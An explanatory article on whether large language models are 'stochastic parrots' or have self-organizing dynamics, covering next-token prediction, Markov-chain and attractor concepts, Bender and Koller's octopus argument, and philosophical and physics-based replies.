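# The stochastic parrot view of large language models and the claim that they have self-organizing dynamics of their own

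## How a language model produces text, and where dynamics can enter

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers disagree about how to characterize this process. The phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and co-authors, describes a system that joins linguistic forms by probability, without reference to meaning. Others hold that the models have lawful, self-organizing dynamics of their own. Both camps describe the same machinery, and much of their vocabulary comes from probability theory and physics.

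### Predicting the next token

A language model's input and output are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are one token each. Other languages use more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Software turns each input token into a list of numbers (a vector), and the network passes these vectors through its layers and outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

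In the textbook's simplified example, the input is "So long and thanks for" and there are four candidates for the next word: "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A sampling program draws one word at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds that word to the end of the text. The network then runs again on the longer text and gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The process repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end of the reply. The text that the network receives at each step is called the context.

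Temperature is the setting that makes the draw more or less random. The program divides every score by the temperature T before applying the softmax, so that token i, with score s_i, gets the probability

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 the probabilities flatten to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The network produces the same scores in all three cases, and only the probabilities differ. As the temperature approaches 0, the top-scoring token is chosen almost every time. Greedy decoding always chooses that token, which removes chance, but Jurafsky and Martin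 note that the resulting text is generic and often repetitive, so most systems sample.

### Predicting by counting

An n-gram table, an older kind of language model, predicts the next word by counting which words followed the last few words in its training text. A bigram table uses only the last word. Jurafsky and Martin build one from three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". "I" occurs three times, and "am" follows it twice and "do" once, so after "I" the table gives "am" a probability of 2/3, "do" 1/3 and every other word zero.

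A persistent problem with counting is that many word sequences never appear in the sample. The textbook's next example uses 9,332 sentences that people asked a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. "I" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" follows it 827 times, which gives a solid estimate of 0.33 for the probability of "want" after "I". But among eight words chosen because they tend to occur together, half of the 64 possible pairs never appear. Longer sequences are even rarer, and the whole web is too small for counting entire sentences, because people keep writing new ones.

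A large language model computes a probability for every possible next token instead of looking it up in a table of sequences, so it can do this after any context, including one that nobody has written before. It can also take in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, but length alone does not distinguish it from a model that counts sequences, since the infini-gram project counts sequences of any length in 5 trillion tokens of text. One dispute is whether the network's computation amounts to more than a smoother way of counting.

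### Training and frozen weights

The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine how it turns a context into scores. Large models have billions of them, and some have trillions. Training sets them in several stages.

In pretraining, the network processes enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and at each point assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the true next token. With the three tokens above, at temperature 1, the loss is about 0.4 if the true token was the one with score 2, and about 1.4 if it was the one with score 1. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

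The resulting model continues text, so it may not answer a question. In an early test, someone asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the model further. Instruction tuning still trains it to predict the next token, but on instructions paired with suitable responses. Reinforcement learning rewards whole answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, as in mathematics, which makes such answers more probable. A finished chatbot's probabilities therefore reflect these later stages as well as the original web text.

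Developers then normally freeze the weights. A frozen model maps a given context to the same probability distribution each time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. A prompt can still change the output a great deal, but it does so through the context and the temporary activity in the network. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the model loses whatever it picked up from a conversation when the conversation ends.

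A growing number of systems are exceptions because they keep updating their parameters during use, which makes training and use harder to distinguish. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes such systems, including one that trains on a long document while processing it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on this kind of "test-time training". *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) comments on a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, who gave a 27-billion-parameter model a damaged version of itself, which it repaired.

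### Four time scales

A fixed function's output depends only on its current input, not on earlier ones. Dynamics enters where something changes in steps, each starting from the result of the one before. The state is whatever, combined with the rule for taking a step, determines the next step, and the trajectory is the sequence of states. For a savings account at 5 percent interest, the state is the balance, and a trajectory might begin 100, 105, 110.25.

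Language models have such sequences in four places. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes three of them as "clocks": training, layers and generated tokens. The fourth is the sequence of turns in experiments that send a model's output back to it as input.

| Time scale | One step | State | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One adjustment of the weights | The weights | The training algorithm |
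| Layers | One layer within a single pass | The vectors for all tokens in the context | The weights and the input text |
| Tokens | One draw, which adds a token to the context | The context | The weights and the temperature |
| Turns | One complete output, which goes into the next input | The text that the loop carries forward | The weights and the rule for building the next input |

These four nest inside one another. A reply of 200 tokens from a model with 60 layers takes 200 passes through the network and 12,000 layer steps, during which the weights do not change. The word "dynamics" can refer to any of the four, so a skill that appears abruptly during training and a conversation that drifts toward one topic are different phenomena, even if people use the same term from physics for both.

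Each layer adds a correction to every token's vector, and a mechanism called attention lets the vectors of different tokens influence one another. There are only between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights, so Farid warns that ideas about long-run behaviour need adapting before they apply here. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls the path of one token through the layers a vertical trajectory, and the path of the newest token's vector from one generation step to the next a horizontal trajectory. It treats the prompt as the initial condition.

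Turns, unlike the other three, need software around the model. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) writes such a feedback loop as a(t+1) = F(a(t)), where a(t) is the text at step t. In the simplest case, F inserts that text into a prompt template (such as "Rewrite the following") and runs the model on it. F therefore includes both the model and the design choices behind the loop. The most consequential choice is the update rule, which determines what the loop keeps, adds or overwrites between steps. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, compares an append rule, which adds each output to the end of a growing transcript, with a replace rule, which overwrites everything with the latest output, and also tests a dialogue format. Even an appending loop may lose earlier text, since in Kaplanski's standard set-up it keeps only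 the most recent 12,000 characters. The same frozen model therefore receives quite different inputs under different rules.

### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process in which the odds of the next state depend only on the present one. Suppose that the chance of sun tomorrow is 0.9 if today is sunny and 0.5 if today is rainy. Today's weather then contains everything relevant to the forecast, and last week's adds nothing. Over a long run five days in six are sunny, whatever the weather on the first day. That long-run mix is the chain's stationary distribution. (Detailed balance is a stricter condition, on how often a chain in equilibrium moves between two states in each direction.)

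A bigram table is a Markov chain whose state is the last word. A large language model is also a Markov chain if the state is the whole context. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model accepts. Each draw moves the chain to a new state by adding a token to the context, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The paper also proves that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, which does not depend on the prompt.

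Their demonstration used two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts, few enough to write out in full. They trained a small GPT-like network on a sequence of 40 digits, in which the three previous digits determined the next one, and read off all the transition probabilities. The chain reached its stationary distribution after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps. The guaranteed speed of convergence also falls as the window grows, so the theorem does not guarantee that a conversation of ordinary length will get near the stationary distribution.

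For GPT-3, a model from 2020, the same table would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries, while the training text had 5 × 10^11 tokens. The equivalence is exact, but nobody could write the table down or fill it by counting. Both a word-pair counter and the largest chatbot are Markov chains, so calling a language model a Markov chain does not identify the kind of computation that produces its probabilities.

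### Attractors, basins and self-organization

An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. For example, one method for finding the square root of 4 repeatedly replaces a positive number x with the average of x and 4/x, and its attractor is 2. Starting from 1, the method gives 2.5, 2.05 and 2.0006. Starting from 10, it gives 5.2, 2.98, 2.16 and 2.01. If the number is changed from 2 to 2.3, the next value is 2.02. An attractor can also be a cycle, as when a thermostat keeps a room's temperature moving back and forth between 19 and 21 degrees and restores that cycle after someone opens a window.

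The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it. The square-root recipe has a second attractor at −2, which it reaches from any negative number. The positive numbers therefore form one basin and the negative numbers the other, with zero as the boundary.

A system can settle into a state without tending to return to it when disturbed. A marble rolling across a flat table eventually stops, but a tap moves it to a new resting place, whereas a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Telling the two cases apart requires starting the marble from several places and pushing it at least once after it stops.

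Applying the idea to text takes some care, partly because sampling disturbs the trajectory at every token, and partly because the state can be defined in different ways. Farid counts the entire text so far as the state. This text only grows, so the system never strictly returns to an earlier state, and a claim that a model has fallen into a loop is a claim about its recent tokens. Kaplanski looks for looser returns by converting outputs into vectors, grouping similar ones, and checking which group a run ends in.

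Self-organization is order that arises from interactions among a system's parts, without anyone outside imposing it on each part. The mechanical examples of synchronization that Farid collects fit this definition well. In 1665 Christiaan Huygens observed that two pendulum clocks hanging from a common beam came to swing in exact opposition, because each clock moved the beam slightly and the beam moved the other clock. Metronomes on a rolling board also fall into a common rhythm. An orchestra led by a conductor doesn't fit the definition, because the conductor gives every player the beat.

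A system can have an attractor without organizing itself. The square-root recipe arrives at 2 because somebody designed it to, and it consists of a single number, with no parts to interact. In a language model, the interacting parts could include the token vectors, which affect one another through attention, and, where several models exchange messages, the models themselves. The training text, the later training stages, the prompt and the update rule could impose order on these parts.

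## The stochastic parrot view in its authors' terms

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could become too big. Models had grown from BERT's 340 million parameters in 2019 to Switch-C's 1.6 trillion in 2021. They defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings, which includes both simple tables of word counts and GPT-3.

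Most of the paper concerns environmental harm, training data and accountability. The authors cite an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives to bear the environmental harm when nobody builds such models for their language, Dhivehi. They also argue that web text overrepresents some groups. GPT-2's developers gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit users in the United States were men. The authors recommend collecting only as much text as a project can document. They also worry about fluent text for which nobody is accountable. They recount that Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning"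 in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

The points about cost and data do not depend on any theory of meaning. The parrot comparison appears in section 6.1, where the paper explains why people take a model's output for meaningful text.

### What the reader supplies

The section opens with a passage by GPT-3, which responded to a prompt about the Russian mercenary group Wagner with a fluent biography of the group's leader. Bender and colleagues call such text "seemingly coherent" because they think coherence depends on what readers do. People in conversation have something to convey, know that they share common ground, and keep track of what the other person probably thinks. Readers of a stranger's text also form a partial picture of who wrote it and what the writer takes for granted.

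"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so. Readers still interpret the text as they would a person's, and the paper argues that any meaning they find is one they have supplied. It defines a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

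Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the reader's part in more detail. To make sense of a sentence, a reader draws on everything they believe about the author and asks what the author meant by it. This means imagining a mind behind the text, which people do by reflex. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA used a simple rule to turn "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", yet his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked with it. The example shows that a feeling of being understood is poor evidence of understanding. But readers use the same reflex on human authors and are usually right, so the example does not settle whether a given system understands.

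In a footnote, the authors deny that steering a model's output toward a chosen style or topic amounts to communicative intent. They suggest testing for intent by asking whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output. Because this test depends on social standing, a new liability law could change the result without any change to the model's weights.

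Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, reads the key passage sentence by sentence, with sympathy and some doubts. Salvaggio defends the authors' reason against the obvious objection that much web text consists of people sharing thoughts with others, arguing that the data preserve the form of those exchanges but lose the intent. Salvaggio finds the claim about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept, because developers use human ratings to fit a model's replies to an imagined reader. That kind of training was not yet standard in 2021.

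### Meaning as a relation

The argument beneath the description is a year older. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding), set out to show that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

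M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding means getting from e to i. For "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. Intents can also concern bank accounts, file systems or a purely imagined world, so the definition does not require physical objects.

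A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their standing meanings, which stay constant across uses. The speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the intent, and the listener infers the intent from that meaning, the situation and guesses about the speaker. In one of their examples, a photographer asks somebody "to do a Napoleon". No dictionary entry for the name includes putting a hand inside one's coat, so the listener has to infer that the photographer wants this pose.

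Bender and Koller claim that form alone provides too little signal to learn either what speakers intend by their expressions (M) or what those expressions conventionally mean (C), and that children do not learn language from form alone. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and English-learning infants learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from recordings.

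### The octopus

Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and typing to each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. O eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately and notices that certain words occur in similar contexts.

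O then grows lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because its function is mostly social and the replies only need to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well accept the reply, since A is the one making sense of it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O can't help, because it can't connect the words with things.

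Bender and Koller also give two narrower, less dramatic examples. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any program outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and then has to answer how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are unfair, and their point is that the unfairness comes from training data that leave out the connection each test requires.

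The story supports two claims, the first more strongly than the second. The first is that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, which follows from the set-up. The second is that O's replies will eventually give O away. The paper illustrates this with GPT-2, which answered A's plea with "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots handle such a plea easily, although they have had training that O never had. The argument for the second claim is that people constantly have new things to say, so O would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system can compute its replies instead of memorizing them, as a neural network does.

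### What they allow once there is more than text

Bender and Koller repeatedly limit their argument to systems trained purely on form. They accept that photographs paired with text can supply some grounding, meaning a link between words and the world, as can dialogues with a record of whether each exchange succeeded. A reading-comprehension dataset records how pieces of text relate in meaning, so a model trained on it might learn some aspects of meaning. They also accept an objection to their Java example, which is that GitHub contains unit tests, short programs that specify what output a piece of code should give for a certain input. If developers equipped a learner to recognize and interpret these tests, it would have "partial grounding".

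They write that even a text-only model learns a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning, including grammatical structure and similarity between words. Accurate translation by a model trained only on separate texts in each language would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding either language. Because they can give this reply, it is hard to name a text task whose successful performance would count as evidence against them.

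These concessions matter more now than in 2020 because developers also train chatbots with human ratings and with programs that check answers. *Polly wants a better argument*, a pseudonymous blog essay, argues that if unit tests give partial grounding, every model trained by reinforcement learning on such signals has some access to meaning by Bender and Koller's standard. The essay adds that restricting the argument to systems trained only on string prediction would exclude the leading models.

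The first half of this dilemma is sound, but only within the limits implied by "partial". Rewarding correct programs gives a model information about what code does, but much less about coconuts or what a particular person is trying to convey. On Bender and Koller's account, a model can learn meaning only to the extent that the added data represent communicative intent, so the answer may differ by subject.

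### The 2026 clarifications

Mitchell and Bender both returned to the phrase in essays on Medium in 2026. Mitchell's *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*, from March, applies the phrase only to language models, not to the larger systems that companies build on them, such as a chatbot that searches the web, runs code and checks its results. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Mitchell also defends the phrase as a guard against treating AI as human, and objects that the 2021 paper did not introduce it for that purpose.

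The 2021 footnote on steering had already separated a model from the system around it. This separation affects what counts as evidence. If a chatbot looks up a timetable and correctly reports that a train has left, its answer is correct partly because of the timetable. Salvaggio doubts that such a connection changes much about meaning, because the train's position reaches the model as more text.

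Bender's *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, from May, calls "stochastic parrot" a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. This fits her earlier remark to the radio station WHYY, in *Artificial voices sound like us*, that the phrase is a way "to make vivid" that the systems do not understand. On this reading, the argument is in the 2020 paper, and any refutation has to start there.

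The May essay also answers people who cite original output as a counterexample. The word "stochastic" already implies novelty, because a system that draws words by probability will produce sequences that nobody has written. Even the table built from the three sentences about Sam can produce "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham", which is not one of them. A new sentence is therefore weak evidence against the view, though a correct solution to a new problem needs more explanation than chance. Bender also allows that models of both images and text may have a thin kind of understanding, which is consistent with what the 2020 paper says about photographs.

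A description can still be wrong, and the authors have also made testable claims alongside it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) states that no actual language understanding takes place when models do well on tests of it, and cites experiments as support. In one, BERT's score on a test of argument comprehension fell to chance once researchers balanced out the words that gave the answers away. Bender also offers an "alternative hypothesis" to claims that models reason, which is that the systems model the distribution of word forms and the people testing them mistake this for reasoning.

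### Meaning without reference

Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on their definition of meaning, and Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject that definition. They point out that people understand "justice", which has no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only as an online record. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so the set of actual stamps cannot fix the concept. All of these stamps would share the role of paying for a letter's delivery.

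According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. The equation f = m·a, which relates force, mass and acceleration, is meaningful to students who couldn't explain the ultimate physical basis of any of the three. A model that links stamps with payment, letters and delivery has therefore acquired part of the meaning of "stamp". The octopus would have part of the meaning of "coconut" but not other parts, such as what a coconut looks like.

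Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others. They also extend the account to intent, arguing that if a model's internal states have conceptual roles and cause its words, those words express something in a semantic sense. They think models probably also do some implicit planning, but offer less evidence for that.

Their examples work well against the idea that every meaningful word needs an object, but less well against Bender and Koller, who allow communicative intents to concern abstract and hypothetical worlds. The two sides disagree about whether relations among words, or among a network's internal states, can add up to meaning without a link to anything else. In 2020, Bender and Koller had already considered the argument that such relations are enough. They answered that neural representations capture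 similarity, but that similarity only weakly reflects meaning and isn't enough for building a catapult. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that matching human judgments of word similarity would not satisfy conceptual role theory, which traditionally also requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) offer a different defence in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a set of vectors, like a set of sounds, fits indefinitely many interpretations. The same kind of network can process sentences, proteins or brain scans, and it receives only numbered tokens in each case. They conclude that structure alone does not determine what the numbers represent. Piantadosi and Hill would reply that the right relationships let a thinker work out what the numbers refer to. The two sides have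 not settled whether a rich enough web of relations has only one plausible interpretation.

### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Another reply accepts that words need reference but denies that each speaker must establish it personally. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) use the mathematician Peano as an example. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Her statement is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Lucy knows nothing true about him, yet she can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model also gets its words from texts with a history of meaningful use, and that may be enough for its words to refer too.

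This directly answers the octopus argument, since the octopus eavesdrops on such a community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can refer to things they know nothing about, but argue that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. In their own example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a baseball bat. They think most people would judge that Sita said something false, so her intention must have helped determine what "bat" meant.

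Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any intention needed for borrowing must be very slight, amounting to a general intention to be part of the linguistic community. They know of no proof that a model can or can't have this intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye try to prove that it can't, but part of their argument is mistaken. They write that "bat" gets the same vector whatever it means, which is true only of the vector that enters the network. In later layers, attention adjusts the vector to the surrounding words, so "bat" has different vectors in a text about cricket and a text about caves. This mistake doesn't affect their broader point that even the adjusted vectors need an interpretation.

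### Training objectives and the information in text

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), warns against confusing the objective of training with what training produces. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and it has produced animals that see and fly. Training that rewards only better predictions could likewise produce models of the world inside a network, if they improve the predictions. Experiments on the networks would have to show whether it has. Piantadosi and Hill similarly hold that nobody can infer what a model means from its architecture, data or objective.

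This counts against one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments. They reason that because models are trained throughout to predict tokens, any beliefs the models have must be about correlations between tokens. By the same reasoning, an animal's beliefs would all have to be about offspring. Bender and Koller's argument, however, does not rely on the training objective. O is hyper-intelligent by stipulation but lacks information. A critic has to show that a capable learner could recover that information from text alone.

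Piantadosi and Hill argue that because human concepts generated the text, a learner can work backwards from the text to the concepts, much as astronomers can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite a result from the study of dynamical systems that a series of single measurements is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions. Their most pertinent evidence is that a model trained on text recovered key features of how colours relate to one another, and that models given a few grounded examples could align their structure with the real one.

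Bender and Koller could fairly answer that those few examples are exactly what they said was missing. But if a few are enough, the octopus was much closer to knowing what a coconut is than the story suggests.

### What can provably be learned from form

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied a version of the unit-test exception mathematically. They asked whether a learner with access to assertions, pieces of text that give indirect clues to meaning, could build representations that preserve relations like sameness of meaning. In code, an assertion might state that "2 + 3" equals "5". This is only more text, but it shows that the two expressions have the same value.

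A learner can recover which expressions are equivalent in languages with a strong form of transparency. Roughly, these are languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 3" does in arithmetic. Learning can fail when context changes the value, as when x depends on earlier lines of a program. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) summarizes the negative result that, for some languages, even a perfect learner with unlimited text and an oracle for semantic information cannot recover which expressions are equivalent. Everyday language depends heavily on context, with words such as "I", "here" and "tomorrow".

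Both results are narrower than the philosophical dispute. In the transparent case, a successful learner learns how expressions relate to each other, whereas Bender and Koller's M relates expressions to intents. Someone could know that two words in an unknown language are synonyms without knowing what either refers to. The negative result concerns exact recovery in certain formal languages, so it does not rule out a model that gets English mostly right. The 2026 paper is closer to practice. It uses information theory to derive limits on how accurately pragmatic meaning, which is what a speaker conveys in context, can be recovered from a text representation.

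Researchers have been divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of people working on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes Ellie Pavlick's proposal to settle the question by studying the models' internal representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone.

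### From a description to the strong hypothesis

Other researchers have turned the phrase "stochastic parrot" into a testable claim. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) write that they are concerned with a claim people often take the term to imply, not with the term itself. Their strong stochastic parrot hypothesis holds that token co-occurrence, surface-level syntax and similar patterns can ultimately explain what models do. They test it with descriptions of invented languages, where following the instructions means going against familiar word patterns, and conclude that the hypothesis is false.

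The restriction to surface patterns is essential because, as Zimmerman and colleagues point out, almost anything counts as pattern matching if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, and then no experiment could provide evidence against the view. They place surface patterns and meaning on a scale from concrete to abstract, with no sharp line between them, and claim that the concrete end is not enough.

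Bender and Koller's argument does not require that a language model only count which word follows which. Their octopus, O, already does more than that, since it groups words by the contexts they share, and they grant in their 2020 paper that models learn grammatical structure and some aspects of meaning. A learner could form very abstract rules about a language and still not know which objects its words refer to or what anyone wants to convey with them. Such a learner would refute the strong hypothesis but would not refute the octopus argument. Zimmerman and colleagues accept a similar limit. They say they have shown that some abstraction exists, but they don't claim human-like understanding or direct grounding in experience.

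The 2021 wording is more open to challenge than the 2020 argument. "Haphazardly stitching together" linguistic forms according to how likely they are to combine sounds like an account of how the network works, which comes close to the strong hypothesis. Evidence that models follow abstract rules makes it a poor description of the mechanism, even if "without any reference to meaning" remains defensible under Bender and Koller's definition. Refuting the 2020 argument would take a model trained on form alone that could still connect words with things outside language. Most current chatbots cannot serve as that test because their developers have also trained them on human ratings, checked answers and often images.

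## The claim that language models organize themselves by laws of their own

Some researchers set aside the question of meaning and study a language model as they would a gas, looking for regularities in the whole without following every part. The strongest case for this approach starts with the fact that engineers write the training algorithm but do not choose the values of the billions of weights, and cannot tell from those values what a model will do. Inside the network, the token vectors change one another through attention. If simple rules nevertheless describe the output, and the same rules hold for different prompts and different companies' models, then saying that a model "joins linguistic forms by probability" would be true but would leave out the most interesting part, much as saying that molecules collide at random leaves out the law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature.

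This case claims that the regularities are intrinsic, lawful and self-organizing. Intrinsic means that they belong to the model and not to the prompt or the software around it. Lawful means that a compact rule predicts them. Self-organizing means that they arise from interaction among parts.

Each claim can be true without the others. If a user asks a model to count up in threes, a compact rule predicts the output, but the rule came from the user. If a model gives the heroes of its stories the same few names whatever the request, the habit is intrinsic, but it may follow no general law. The softmax formula predicts exactly how temperature changes the probabilities in any model, but engineers wrote the formula; it did not arise through self-organization. If twenty copies of a model exchange messages until they agree on a made-up word, the agreement arises from their interaction, but it might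 disappear if the experimenter changed who talks to whom.

### From a physics of outputs to a popular refutation

Physicists argue most directly that language models follow laws of their own. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) want a macroscopic theory of AI systems, which would describe a model's outputs through measurable quantities without referring to its weights. They report evidence consistent with a tendency toward detailed balance, and conjecture that language models in general have this tendency. More speculatively, they suggest that models implicitly learn a function that ranks possible outputs, instead of learning sets of rules.

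An article on the technology site HackerNoon treats this as a refutation of the stochastic parrot view. Its author stopped using the term "stochastic parrot" after years of doing so, having read about detailed balance, which the article describes as a property of systems that are going somewhere. The article concludes that models are goal-directed and move downhill toward correct answers.

A system can satisfy detailed balance without moving toward a goal. In the earlier weather example, five days in six are sunny, so the chance that a given day is sunny and the next one rainy is 5/6 × 0.1 = 1/12. The chance that a given day is rainy and the next one sunny is 1/6 × 0.5 = 1/12. Because these chances are equal, the weather satisfies detailed balance, yet it has no goal. A table of word pairs can satisfy it too, so detailed balance alone is not enough to distinguish a stochastic parrot from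 another kind of system. The article also treats individual tokens as steps of the descent, whereas Song and colleagues measured transitions between whole outputs.

The article's best evidence is that a model found a sign error in a billing calculation, which the author had missed for two years. The model's explanation pointed to a conflict between the code, the database and the labels that users see. This is a reason to doubt that surface patterns explain what models do. It does not depend on physics, so it would hold even if the models' outputs violated detailed balance.

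### Abilities that no single part has

An artificial neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on a number that depends on the total. A trained network of these neurons can recognize a cat, although no single neuron can. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) argues that such abilities are emergent in the same sense as many phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology, because they come from cooperation among simple components that lack them.

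Havlík draws on Mark Bedau's idea of weak emergence, which applies when the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it. The usual example is a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell follows a simple rule about its neighbours. For some of these grids, nobody can work out the thousandth step without computing the 999 before it. Havlík thinks the same is true of training, and that nobody can derive a model's eventual abilities from its neurons or its data. Networks can also be extremely sensitive to their initial weights. In one experiment Havlík cites, changing a single weight by about 0.0000000001 at the start had as much effect as choosing them all afresh.

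Havlík cites grokking, an effect that OpenAI researchers described in 2022, as evidence against the stochastic parrot view. A network first memorizes its training examples and does no better than chance on new ones. If training continues long after that, its accuracy on new examples sometimes suddenly becomes nearly perfect. Havlík sees in this change the difference between repeating stored examples and grasping a general pattern.

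Grokking refutes the idea that networks can only repeat what they have stored. Havlík takes "stochastic parrots" to mean networks of that kind, but Bender and colleagues described a system that recombines linguistic forms, which routinely produces new sequences. Grokking also happens during training, so it is not evidence that a finished model has dynamics of its own when it generates text.

Weak emergence is also an odd basis for claiming that language models follow laws of their own. If the only way to learn what a system will do is to run it, no compact rule predicts its behavior. A system that is unpredictable in detail can still be regular on average, as the climate is despite unpredictable weather, but someone has to find that regularity.

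Marín (2025), in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, uses another idea from the study of complex systems, the biologist Stuart Kauffman's "adjacent possible", which is the set of next steps that a system's history has put within reach. In a story, for example, the opening characters and setting limit what can happen later. Marín argues that this dependence on history makes language models non-ergodic. In an ergodic system, the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs, so the starting point eventually stops mattering.

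Zekri and colleagues' theorem contradicts this for the models it covers, since the prompt does not affect their long-run mix of states. History still matters in practice, because a model can take far longer than any real conversation to reach that mix. But this is a weaker claim than the one Marín says he has proved.

### A shorter description that replaces the detailed one

Havlík treats the lack of a shortcut as the sign of emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, require almost the opposite. In their view, a system has emergent properties only if a shorter description, with fewer variables, can predict its behaviour without the underlying details. Their main example is fluid dynamics, which uses bulk properties such as pressure to predict how water flows, without the position and momentum of each molecule. They don't require the change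 to be abrupt, and they don't consider a surprising ability enough to establish emergence.

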